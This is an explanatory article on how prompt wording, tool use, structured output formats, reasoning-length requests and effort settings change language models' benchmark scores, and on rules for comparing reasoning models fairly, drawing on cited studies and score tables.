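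Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this measure to test whether tools make comparisons more stable. Tools might help because a calculator or a chemistry program returns the same result however the user words the question. The researchers tested six open models with five wordings of the instruction on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and none of the results are for a model in thinking mode.

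One question gives a molecule's structure in chemical notation and asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). The answer is 10, from eight carbon atoms and two bromine atoms. Under four of the five wordings, Qwen3-8B called a tool that counts heavy atoms and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, the model counted the atoms in its own text, ran out of tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already contained the tool's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

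The same thing happened on a larger scale. On the molecule questions, the median wording spread of a model pair was 17 points when the models could call tools and 2 points when the prompt supplied the results. Tools raised every model's accuracy, but they also widened the spread for 37 of 60 combinations of model pair and notation, compared with reasoning without tools.

### Why tools widened the spread

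A model that may call a tool has an accuracy of

accuracy without a call + share of calls × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without one)

On the molecule questions, models were right 97% to 100% of the time when they called a tool, so their scores depended mostly on how often they called one. The share of questions on which Qwen3-8B called a tool varied by 43 percentage points across the five wordings. If a model were right 98% of the time with a call and 50% without one, a change that large would move its score by 0.43 × 48, or about 21 points, and would change the gap between it and a model that always called the tool by the same amount.

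Asking for only the answer discouraged tool calls the most. Under that wording, the older Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of cases, compared with at least 61% under the other wordings. Once the request was removed, it called tools under every wording. But the request explained little of the variation for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and no single wording was the worst for every model.

With four times as many tokens, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 almost never ran out, but how often they called the tools still varied as much as before. Running out of tokens therefore wasn't the main cause, at least for these two models. On the molecule questions, either of two other changes made the models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested call the tools nearly every time, and the extra spread disappeared. One was to use each model's built-in format for tool calls instead of plain text, and the other was to describe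 the tools differently.

Comparisons were much more stable without tools. No pair changed order by a clear margin when the models reasoned and then answered, whereas with tools, 4 of the 15 pairs did so on molecules and 4 on music. On the graph questions, the median spread was 25 points when the scorer used the first token of the response and 5 points when it used a final answer line, which fits the argument of Hua and colleagues. This change in scoring made almost no difference on molecules and music.

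The range of scores depends on how many wordings the tester tries, because adding a wording can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. With ten wordings instead of five, the range on the molecule questions with tools was typically almost three times as large. A reported range therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of wordings.

Choosing a model based on one wording can work well even when the spread is large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski picked the best model under one wording and scored it under the other four. The choice lost an average of 3 points on music and less than 1 point in the other subjects, because the models that changed places usually had similar scores.

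### Personas, politeness and promised rewards

Some additions to a prompt, such as "you are an expert chemist", "please" or the offer of a tip, contain no information about the question. In a series of *Prompting Science Reports* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School tested such additions on difficult multiple-choice questions. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, but had little effect on the average score. Tips and threats generally had no significant effect on scores, and expert personas generally didn't improve them.

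Brittlebench reports similar results for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 1.0 point when the prompt gave it a persona and 0.6 when the prompt included an emotional phrase. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 43.5% to 28.7% with a persona. The lower score is close to guessing, which suggests that the persona often kept the model from giving an answer the scorer could read, since a sentence about the model's role is unlikely to remove so much knowledge.

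"Think step by step" is different because it can change how much the model writes. It can make a model that would otherwise answer directly write out its reasoning first, which improves the answer in some cases. A reasoning model already does this, so the instruction adds less. The Wharton researchers found that it gave reasoning models only marginal gains, if any, and made them take longer to answer. This agrees with OpenAI's advice that such models don't need the instruction.

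### Do models obey a limit on their reasoning?

A tester may also ask the model to reason briefly or to use no more than a stated number of tokens. Unlike an output cap, such a request doesn't stop the model if it goes on too long. Verma asked two Qwen3 models with thinking on to keep their reasoning on GSM8K within three different limits, and averaged the results over five seeds:

| Requested limit | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B accuracy |
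|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the lowest limit on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that the request didn't control the length and that each model moved towards the length the problem needed. But the request had some effect, since Qwen3-8B used 70% more tokens and Qwen3-30B-A3B used 42% more when Verma asked for four times as many. Accuracy didn't rise with the limit, probably because even the shorter reasoning was long enough for school mathematics.

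On harder questions, the stated number had even less effect. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and stated a limit between 512 and 16,384 tokens. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17% compared with no request. But raising the stated limit 32-fold lengthened the median reasoning on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The model stayed within the limit on 1.9% of attempts at 512 tokens and 99.2% at 16,384, because most of its reasoning was shorter than 16,384 tokens regardless of the stated limit.

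Carlon and colleagues also tried to identify the stated number from the model's hidden states. They were more than 90% accurate at the end of the prompt, but mostly no better than chance once the reasoning had begun. The model had evidently encoded the number, but there was little sign that it kept track of it during the reasoning.

A request without a number worked better. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Carlon and colleagues asked the same model to be concise and to have a usable answer early. The median length of its reasoning fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. When they stopped the reasoning after 512 tokens and made the model answer, it scored 63.5% with this request and 59.7% without it. When they stopped the reasoning after 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 percentage point, which chance could explain.

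Most of the gain at 512 tokens seems to come from shorter responses, because the share of questions that the model finished correctly before the stop rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. The instruction may also have improved the order of the work, since the model did 2.7 points better even on questions it left unfinished under both prompts. In a test that gives no marks for unfinished responses, the same request could help much more. Two prompts that differ only in the word "briefly" may then get very different scores because one leads to more truncation. A tester needs to check the truncation rate under each prompt before attributing such a difference to the model's understanding of the words.

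Effort settings change the length of a model's reasoning more reliably than a token limit stated in the prompt. When Carlon and colleagues stopped the reasoning of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at 512 tokens, the models scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher at low and medium effort than at high effort, mainly because they had finished more often. Stating a token limit as well as setting the effort did not consistently help. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had enough tokens to finish.

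### How much is known about current reasoning models?

The strongest evidence of large wording effects comes from studies that used older models, read answers from option probabilities, badly damaged the text or made tool calls optional. There is much less evidence about models that reason at length before answering. In repeated runs by Sun, Lin and colleagues, moving the instruction changed the average scores of small reasoning models only a little, but reordering the answer options changed them more, so these models were still sensitive to some features of the prompt.

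Claude Opus 4.5 is the best documented of the larger models. Good paraphrases changed its average score by less than half a point, and writing out its steps made it slightly more robust to damaged text. But that test used a step-by-step prompt, which differs from long reasoning in thinking mode. GPT-5 lost about 5 points when questions were paraphrased, but this was with minimal reasoning, and there are signs that something else affected the comparison. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

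Judging from similar cases, an ordinary paraphrase probably changes a reasoning model's average score by a point or two at most, provided the model has enough tokens and the scorer is reliable. To measure the effect directly, a tester would have to run a current model at its normal effort on several paraphrases that people had checked, and also repeat the original prompt unchanged. Without those repeats, the tester couldn't tell whether a small difference came from the wording or from chance.

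## Does prescribing the form of the answer make models reason worse?

Asking for an answer in JSON changes both the wording of the prompt and what the model has to write. JSON puts each piece of information in a named field so that programs can read it easily. A response to the question about integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 might be {"reasoning": "999 − 499 − 199 + 99 = 400", "answer": 400}. A better scorer can recover a correct answer that was missed in such a response, but it can't fix the answer if the required form makes the model skip steps or get them wrong.

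### Asking, forcing and reformatting

A tester can simply ask for the form in the prompt. The model may comply, but nothing stops it from writing something else.

*Constrained decoding* forces the form. Before the model picks each token, software blocks every token that would break the rules of the notation and divides the probability among the rest:

new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

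Suppose the model has opened the answer field and gives "Let" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. If the required format allows only a number next, the software blocks "Let", and the probability of "4" rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. The model would probably have started working on the problem, but now it has to output a number.

A tester can also let the model solve the problem in its own way and then have it put the result into JSON, either later in the same response or in a second call.

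The order of the fields matters too. A model writes from beginning to end, so if the answer field comes first, the model answers before writing any working.

### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that prescribed formats made models reason worse. They tested several models on GSM8K with nine versions of each prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed the fields of a JSON response. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed.

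They argued that unreadable output wasn't the main cause, but their own figures suggest it was for two models. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses and 23% of Llama 3 8B's were unreadable, and these models lost 63 and 26 points respectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no unreadable responses, so its loss needs another explanation. It may have given its answer before reasoning. In a related test with the provider's JSON mode switched on, it did so in every response to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names.

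In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts for free and structured answers weren't comparable. One prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, JSON or any fields. When Kurt reran the tests with better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 78% in a forced format and 77% in free text on GSM8K, and 77% in a forced format and 73% in free text on the last-letter puzzle. The puzzle has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain is about six answers. Kurt also works for a company that develops constrained decoding. Still, the rerun makes it hard to believe that forcing a format always does serious harm.

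Field order explains even more of the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to dylancastillo.co's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024). Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Renaming the answer field "solution" put the reasoning first. Gemini then scored 93.0% on GSM8K with forced JSON, compared with 47.8% in the original study and 93.7% in free text. But on puzzles about tracking swapped objects, Gemini still scored lower with forced JSON (86.2%) than in free text (97.2%).

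### Ten models and four formats

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, avoided the problem of field order by using a simple form that put the reasoning before the answer. They tested it in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each response could use up to 8,192 tokens, and thinking was off.

A correct answer counted even if the response broke the format. On MATH-500, the researchers replaced their extraction rules with a model judge because the rules missed many correct answers in formatted responses. This reduced the average loss on that benchmark from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from scoring errors.

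The table gives each model's average score in free text and the average change, in percentage points, when the prompt asked for a format and when software also forced it:

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format also forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
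| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues ran 144 paired tests on the six open models at the top, comparing results with and without forcing for each combination of model, benchmark and format. They found 72 significant losses and 4 significant gains. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between losses and gains, so it could explain the 4 gains but not the 72 losses.

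The tests aren't independent, because each model answered each question in free text only once and eight comparisons share those answers. A lucky free-text run could produce several losses at once, but it couldn't easily produce so many across six models. Only 6 of the losses were on GPQA Diamond, but a loss of a few points is hardest to detect on that benchmark because it has only 198 questions.

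The three newer closed models did no worse on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles it solved only in a structured format and found that most of its free-text answers contained real reasoning errors. A field for reasoning may have led the model to work through the clues more carefully.

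On MATH-500, forcing GPT-5.4 nano to answer in JSON raised its score by 2 points, while forcing it to answer in XML lowered its score by 59. Under forced XML, the model often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same forced XML prompt.

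The open models may have lost accuracy because they wrote less. Structured responses were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of cases, and right answers became wrong most often when the length changed a lot in either direction. Overall, 24.1% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. But these runs used a temperature of 1, so some of those changes were due to chance.

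### Does the damage come from the request or from forcing?

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to asking for a format in the prompt, rather than to enforcing it. They found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open model, benchmark and format, and in 36 of those it appeared as soon as the prompt asked for the format. On average, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

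Verma reached the opposite conclusion in a chapter called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". It describes a test of three open models on 200 GSM8K questions, with five seeds and thinking off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Forcing the format lowered its score by 1.2 points in Verma's test and by about 2 in the other. Asking for the format raised its score by 4.2 points on GSM8K but lowered it by an average of 6.6 on the harder benchmarks. The difficulty of the questions could explain this difference. The gain on GSM8K may also come partly from scoring, since an answer field makes the answer easier to extract.

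The claim in Verma's title therefore depends mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points when software forced the format. Lee and colleagues didn't test that model, so their results don't contradict this result. The chapter doesn't show the JSON schema (the specification of the fields), so it's unclear how much space the forced format left for reasoning. Kurt found no such loss for the similar Llama 3 8B when the schema had a reasoning field and the prompt explained it.

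Other evidence suggests that the effect of forcing a format depends on the model. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned ones on text-generation tasks. So neither the request for a format nor the decoder that enforces it is a safe general explanation for worse performance.

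Verma's first attempt at the experiment also shows how a token limit can look like an effect of format. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, compared with its usual score of about 92%. Verma had left thinking on in that condition, and most of the reasoning hit the token limit. Turning thinking off in every condition removed the problem.

Forcing the format makes output much easier for programs to read. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, although accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Verma found a similar difference between form and content in tool calls, which can be valid but still use the wrong function or the wrong values. Forcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

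### When the form also prescribes the working

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much more demanding form. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, and describe possible mistakes. Each step needed a description, an operation, inputs, a result and a check, and the final answer came last.

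To separate the effect of JSON from that of long instructions, Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The questions were 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and the cap was 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
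| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and requiring JSON lowered it by another 28. But the token cap cut off 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of those 49 were wrong. These truncated responses account for nearly all its JSON errors. Its JSON score rose to 81.7% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with 8,192.

That is higher than the 80.7% that Haiku scored in prose with the smaller cap. Fan didn't run the prose control with a larger cap, so there is little evidence that JSON itself harms Haiku when the response has enough tokens. Fan classifies most of Haiku's failures as missing reasoning and suggests that the model stopped reasoning early to fill in the fields. Truncation is a simpler explanation for missing steps in a response that hit the cap.

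The larger cap also helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. They allowed 8,192 tokens and asked for only two fields, which take far fewer tokens to fill in, so the two studies don't really disagree about Haiku.

GPT-4o-mini is a better example of a required format making the answer itself worse. It scored 19 points lower in JSON than in the matched prose, even though none of its responses reached the cap. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens changed its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the gap to the model's limited capacity, which it has to divide between the mathematics and keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields.

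But JSON's punctuation can't be the whole problem. In another set of runs, Fan compared four JSON forms with free text:

| Form | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, separate steps, then answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Full detailed form | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

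GPT-4o-mini did about as well with one field for reasoning and one for the answer as it did in free text. It lost accuracy when the form split the reasoning into several fields and specified what went in each. The number of fields, the depth of nesting and the length of the prompt increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them lowered accuracy.

GPT-4o's score of 17.0% with the answer-only form probably has a different cause, since that form leaves no place for working. Haiku scored 89.7% with the same form, perhaps because it wrote out its working anyway. Requiring a function call had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 10% when it had to submit its answer through the call and 57% when the call was optional. When the call was required, it usually wrote only the call.

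Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to handle a demanding form, but the evidence for Sonnet is less stable than the table suggests. Sonnet originally scored 93% with the full form, then 60% and 63% in two later reruns, while its scores in free text and with the simpler forms stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and keeps the original score in the comparison of forms. That may be right, but the drop could also mean that the demanding form sometimes harms Sonnet's performance. Fan doesn't report how many of the rerun responses hit the cap.

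### What do seven lost AIME answers show?

Fan also argues that answering in JSON can lower the accuracy of the strongest closed models when the questions are hard enough. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 got 128 right in free text and 121 in JSON, a loss of 5.3 percentage points. It solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON.

By the same coin-toss reasoning as in McNemar's test, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, is

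2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) ÷ 2^13 = 9.2%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 13 tosses. Chance would produce such a result about one time in eleven, which is a reason to run a larger test but doesn't establish a loss. The true difference could be close to zero or as large as about 10 points. There was also no matched prose prompt for Opus, so even a real loss might come from the longer instructions.

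On GPQA Diamond, Opus solved 17 questions only in free text and 9 only in JSON, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.17). Fan pools the two benchmarks and gets p = 0.024, but calls this analysis exploratory. Adding 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the split was 41 to 40, raises p to 0.17.

Fan leaves out the last test on the grounds that its questions were too hard for an effect to appear. But Opus answered 28.8% of them correctly in free text, or about 144 questions, and a format that seriously harmed its reasoning could have made it get many of those wrong. The results are compatible with a small loss for Opus, but they don't establish one.

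### Why did another study find almost no effect?

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight sets of questions and varied the persona in the prompt. Like Lee and colleagues, they asked for a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

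The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each tested at two levels of significance. At the usual 5% level, only two comparisons showed an effect of format. YAML raised GPT-4o's score on a last-letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%, and JSON lowered its score on tracking swapped objects from 99.2% to 96.5%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

The claim of "no causal effect" is still too strong, because a non-significant result can mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, but this 8-point gain was not statistically significant. On GSM8K, Yuan and colleagues used only the first 200 questions, and GPT-4o got about 95% of them right in every format, so we can't tell from these results whether a format harms reasoning on hard questions.

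Fan's results for GPT-4o fit this null result well. Even on hard mathematics, the two-field JSON form did not lower GPT-4o's score, which fell only when the form was more complicated or left no room for working. The losses Lee and colleagues found with two fields were mainly in smaller open models. Yuan and colleagues also found that small models were more sensitive, with an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios.

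They found OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, more resilient than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A likely reason is that o3 does most of its reasoning before writing the visible response, so the prescribed form applies mainly to the final answer.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues' tests with thinking turned on support that explanation. The model could write its working freely, and only the answer that followed had to fit the format. Across the six open models and three reasoning benchmarks, the format's average effect mostly ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4, compared with free-text answers with thinking also on.

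For example, with thinking off, prescribing a format lowered Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 score by about 7 points on average. Turning thinking on raised its free-text score from 84.4% to 93.7%. The model then had much more working to do before it could fill in the fields, but no combination of format and prompt lowered its score by more than 2.4 points from that level.

The 8,192-token cap makes some of the other results with thinking on less informative. Olmo 3 7B scored 69.3% on the logic puzzles with thinking off and 51.7% with it on, even in free text, probably because it often ran out of tokens. That much truncation lowers the score in every format, so it can hide a loss that the format would otherwise cause.

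When thinking is off, a second call can separate answering the question from formatting the answer. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text, then gave it that answer and asked for the required format. This significantly improved the score in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single structured response and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

When reformatting its answer in a second call, the model sometimes did more than copy it, as also happened with the second call that Jo and colleagues used to read answers. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher after reformatting than in the original free text, so the second call must have corrected some answers or made them easier to extract.

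Fan tried to get the same benefit from a single response by telling the model to solve the problem in prose first and then write the JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% this way, compared with 37.4% when it had to reason inside the full form and 59.6% in free text. But the final JSON had far fewer fields than the full form, which explains part of the gain. In the earlier comparison, the model had scored 47.1% with a form of similar size and no prose first, which suggests that writing the prose first also helped. For Haiku, the simpler form alone had already removed the loss, so there is no sign that the order helped.

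Software can also switch the model from free text to a strict format. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason freely in ordinary language until it produces a trigger token, then start constrained decoding so that a program can still rely on the form of the answer.

Thinking first helps less when the format applies to the whole text. On a set of writing tasks, Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX lowered a model judge's rating of GPT-5 nano's text by 4.8 points. With more thinking, the loss was 7.9 points. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse. When GPT-5 nano wrote the text normally and converted it in a second call, the loss was only about 1 point.

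## How should two reasoning models be compared?

Reasoning models differ in price, in how much they write and in how much they gain from writing more. A test that treats two of them equally in one respect therefore treats them unequally in another, and the tester has to choose what to hold equal. There are four common rules:

| Rule | Question it settles | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Same output cap | Which model does better within this limit? | The briefer one, if the cap is tight |
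| Same cost | Which model gets more right for the money? | The cheaper or briefer one |
| Each at its best setting | How much can each model do? | The one that gains most from long reasoning |
| Curve of accuracy against tokens used | Which model leads at which budget? | Neither, but there may be no single winner |

Comparing two models under the same token cap suits a buyer with a hard limit, but their ranking may reverse at a larger cap. The models may also use different numbers of tokens under the same cap. For example, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, one model may stop after 2,000 while the other needs all 4,000.

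Comparing models at equal cost matters when a small gain in score is expensive. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines a set of benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The Decoder reported that running Claude Fable 5 on the index cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. For the same money, Opus could have tried every question twice, which would help a user who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A tester can also lower the effort setting of the more expensive model until the two costs match.

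However, prices change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5.1 and $40 with Fable 5.2, so a response of the same length now costs 20% less. For this reason, the BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) plots accuracy against tokens instead of price.

### The best setting is not always the highest

A tester who wants to measure each model at its best has to try several settings. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending business, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best at high effort. The *System Card* (2026) originally said the model did best at maximum effort, and Anthropic corrected this two days later.

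Trying several settings and keeping the highest score biases the result upward. Epoch AI does this in its capabilities index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it takes a model's highest score across effort settings and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Suppose a model's true score is the same at five settings, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points. The highest of the five will then be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested only once will be correct on average. To avoid this bias, a tester can choose the setting on practice questions, then score the model in a fresh run on different questions.

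The rule can also change the size of a lead without changing the order. Digital Applied's (2026) account of the Fable 5 system card gives results on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming test. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every level. Fable 5's lead was therefore about 6 points at low effort and about 25 at maximum. Someone who uses the default setting may get neither result. Claude Opus 5, for example, has five effort levels and defaults to the third, high, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

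### Reading a curve

To draw a curve, the tester runs each model at several effort settings and plots its accuracy against the average number of tokens it used. The token count has to include hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* uses the provider's reported number of reasoning tokens, even if the provider doesn't show the text.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives one point per model for APEX-Agents, a test of agents on work in law, banking and consulting:

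| Model and effort | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 49.6% ± 3.9 | 3.10 million |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 45.0% ± 4.1 | 924,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 42.5% ± 4.0 | 957,000 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 38.4% ± 3.9 | 1.46 million |

At these settings, Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and used fewer tokens. Gemini scored 4.6 points higher than Fable 5 but used more than three times as many tokens. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that Gemini's lead is real, and a single data point isn't enough to predict how Fable 5 would score with 3 million tokens.

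A curve takes less compute to produce if the evaluator applies different caps to one set of saved responses, as Zeng and colleagues did. The resulting scores are correct for a cap that cuts responses short, but too low for a lower effort setting, at which the model would have reasoned more briefly and finished.

### One prompt for both models, or one for each?

A shared prompt shows how two models respond to the same instruction, but it favours whichever model it happens to suit, which may well be the one the tester used to write and debug it. Tuning a prompt for each model shows what each can do for a user who knows it well. This favours the model that gets more of the tester's time, and if the tester adjusts a prompt after seeing the test scores, the prompt also becomes fitted to those particular questions. A fairer method is to try the same number of prompts on each model, choose each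 model's best prompt using practice questions, and score it on new ones.

The choice of prompt and temperature seems to matter little for reasoning models on simple tests. In a post on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI examined how four public code libraries run GPQA Diamond. Each used a different prompt, only two of which included an instruction to think step by step, and the default temperature ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open gpt-oss at high effort, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain this six-point range, since the benchmark has only 198 questions and repeated runs of one unchanged implementation varied about as much.

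Agents' scores depend more on their set-up, because the *scaffold*, the software that runs an agent, also supplies its tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out how much a model can do.

### What do companies and testers report?

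Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, mostly follows the best-setting rule. Each score is at the model's highest available effort unless a note lists a different setting. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% at its highest effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Fable's 8-point lead over Gemini would shrink if Gemini scored higher with more effort. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so the 76.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber can't be used to rank the models. The table doesn't list output caps, run counts or margins of error, and Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods.

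Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 used maximum effort, default sampling and an average of five trials for most scores. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own system cards instead of rerunning the tests. Each company therefore chose the test conditions for its own model, so the table compares best published results.

Independent testers run the models themselves, but they don't hold every condition equal either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its conditions as identical for all models, but it sets the output cap to the largest each developer allows, so the cap can differ between two reasoning models in the same ranking. Using the largest cap reduces truncation but lets some models write more than others. The prompts are zero-shot, and the temperature is 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends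 another.

The number of repeats varies with the benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond once, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and 40 hard physics problems from CritPt five times. If a request fails, the software retries it up to 30 times, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures.

For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature, a zero-shot prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and no system prompt. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on a set of hard mathematics problems. Its answer extractor accepts only "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, often broke this format and so averaged 15%, which is worse than guessing.

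Another evaluator, Vals AI, reports its settings alongside the scores in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It used maximum effort, a cap of 128,000 tokens and default sampling, and it gives a margin of error for most results. Readers can therefore see which rule the comparison follows.

### Are the labs' own scores too high?

Since developers choose their own settings, they could choose flattering ones. Epoch AI checked this by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores for one model from each of eight labs with its own results:

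| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

To test a difference, Epoch divided it by the standard error. For GPT-5, this gives 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 0.55, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. None of the eight differences was significant.

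The comparison is good evidence against large exaggeration in the published scores, but not against small exaggeration. GPT-5's published score would have had to exceed Epoch's by 4.3 points for the difference to count as significant, and Claude's by 6.3 points. Six of the seven scores that labs reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. These seven exclude Mistral's score, which came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Epoch's standard errors seem to include variation from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same 198 questions, so this variation can't explain a difference between their scores, and a gap too small to pass Epoch's test could still be real.

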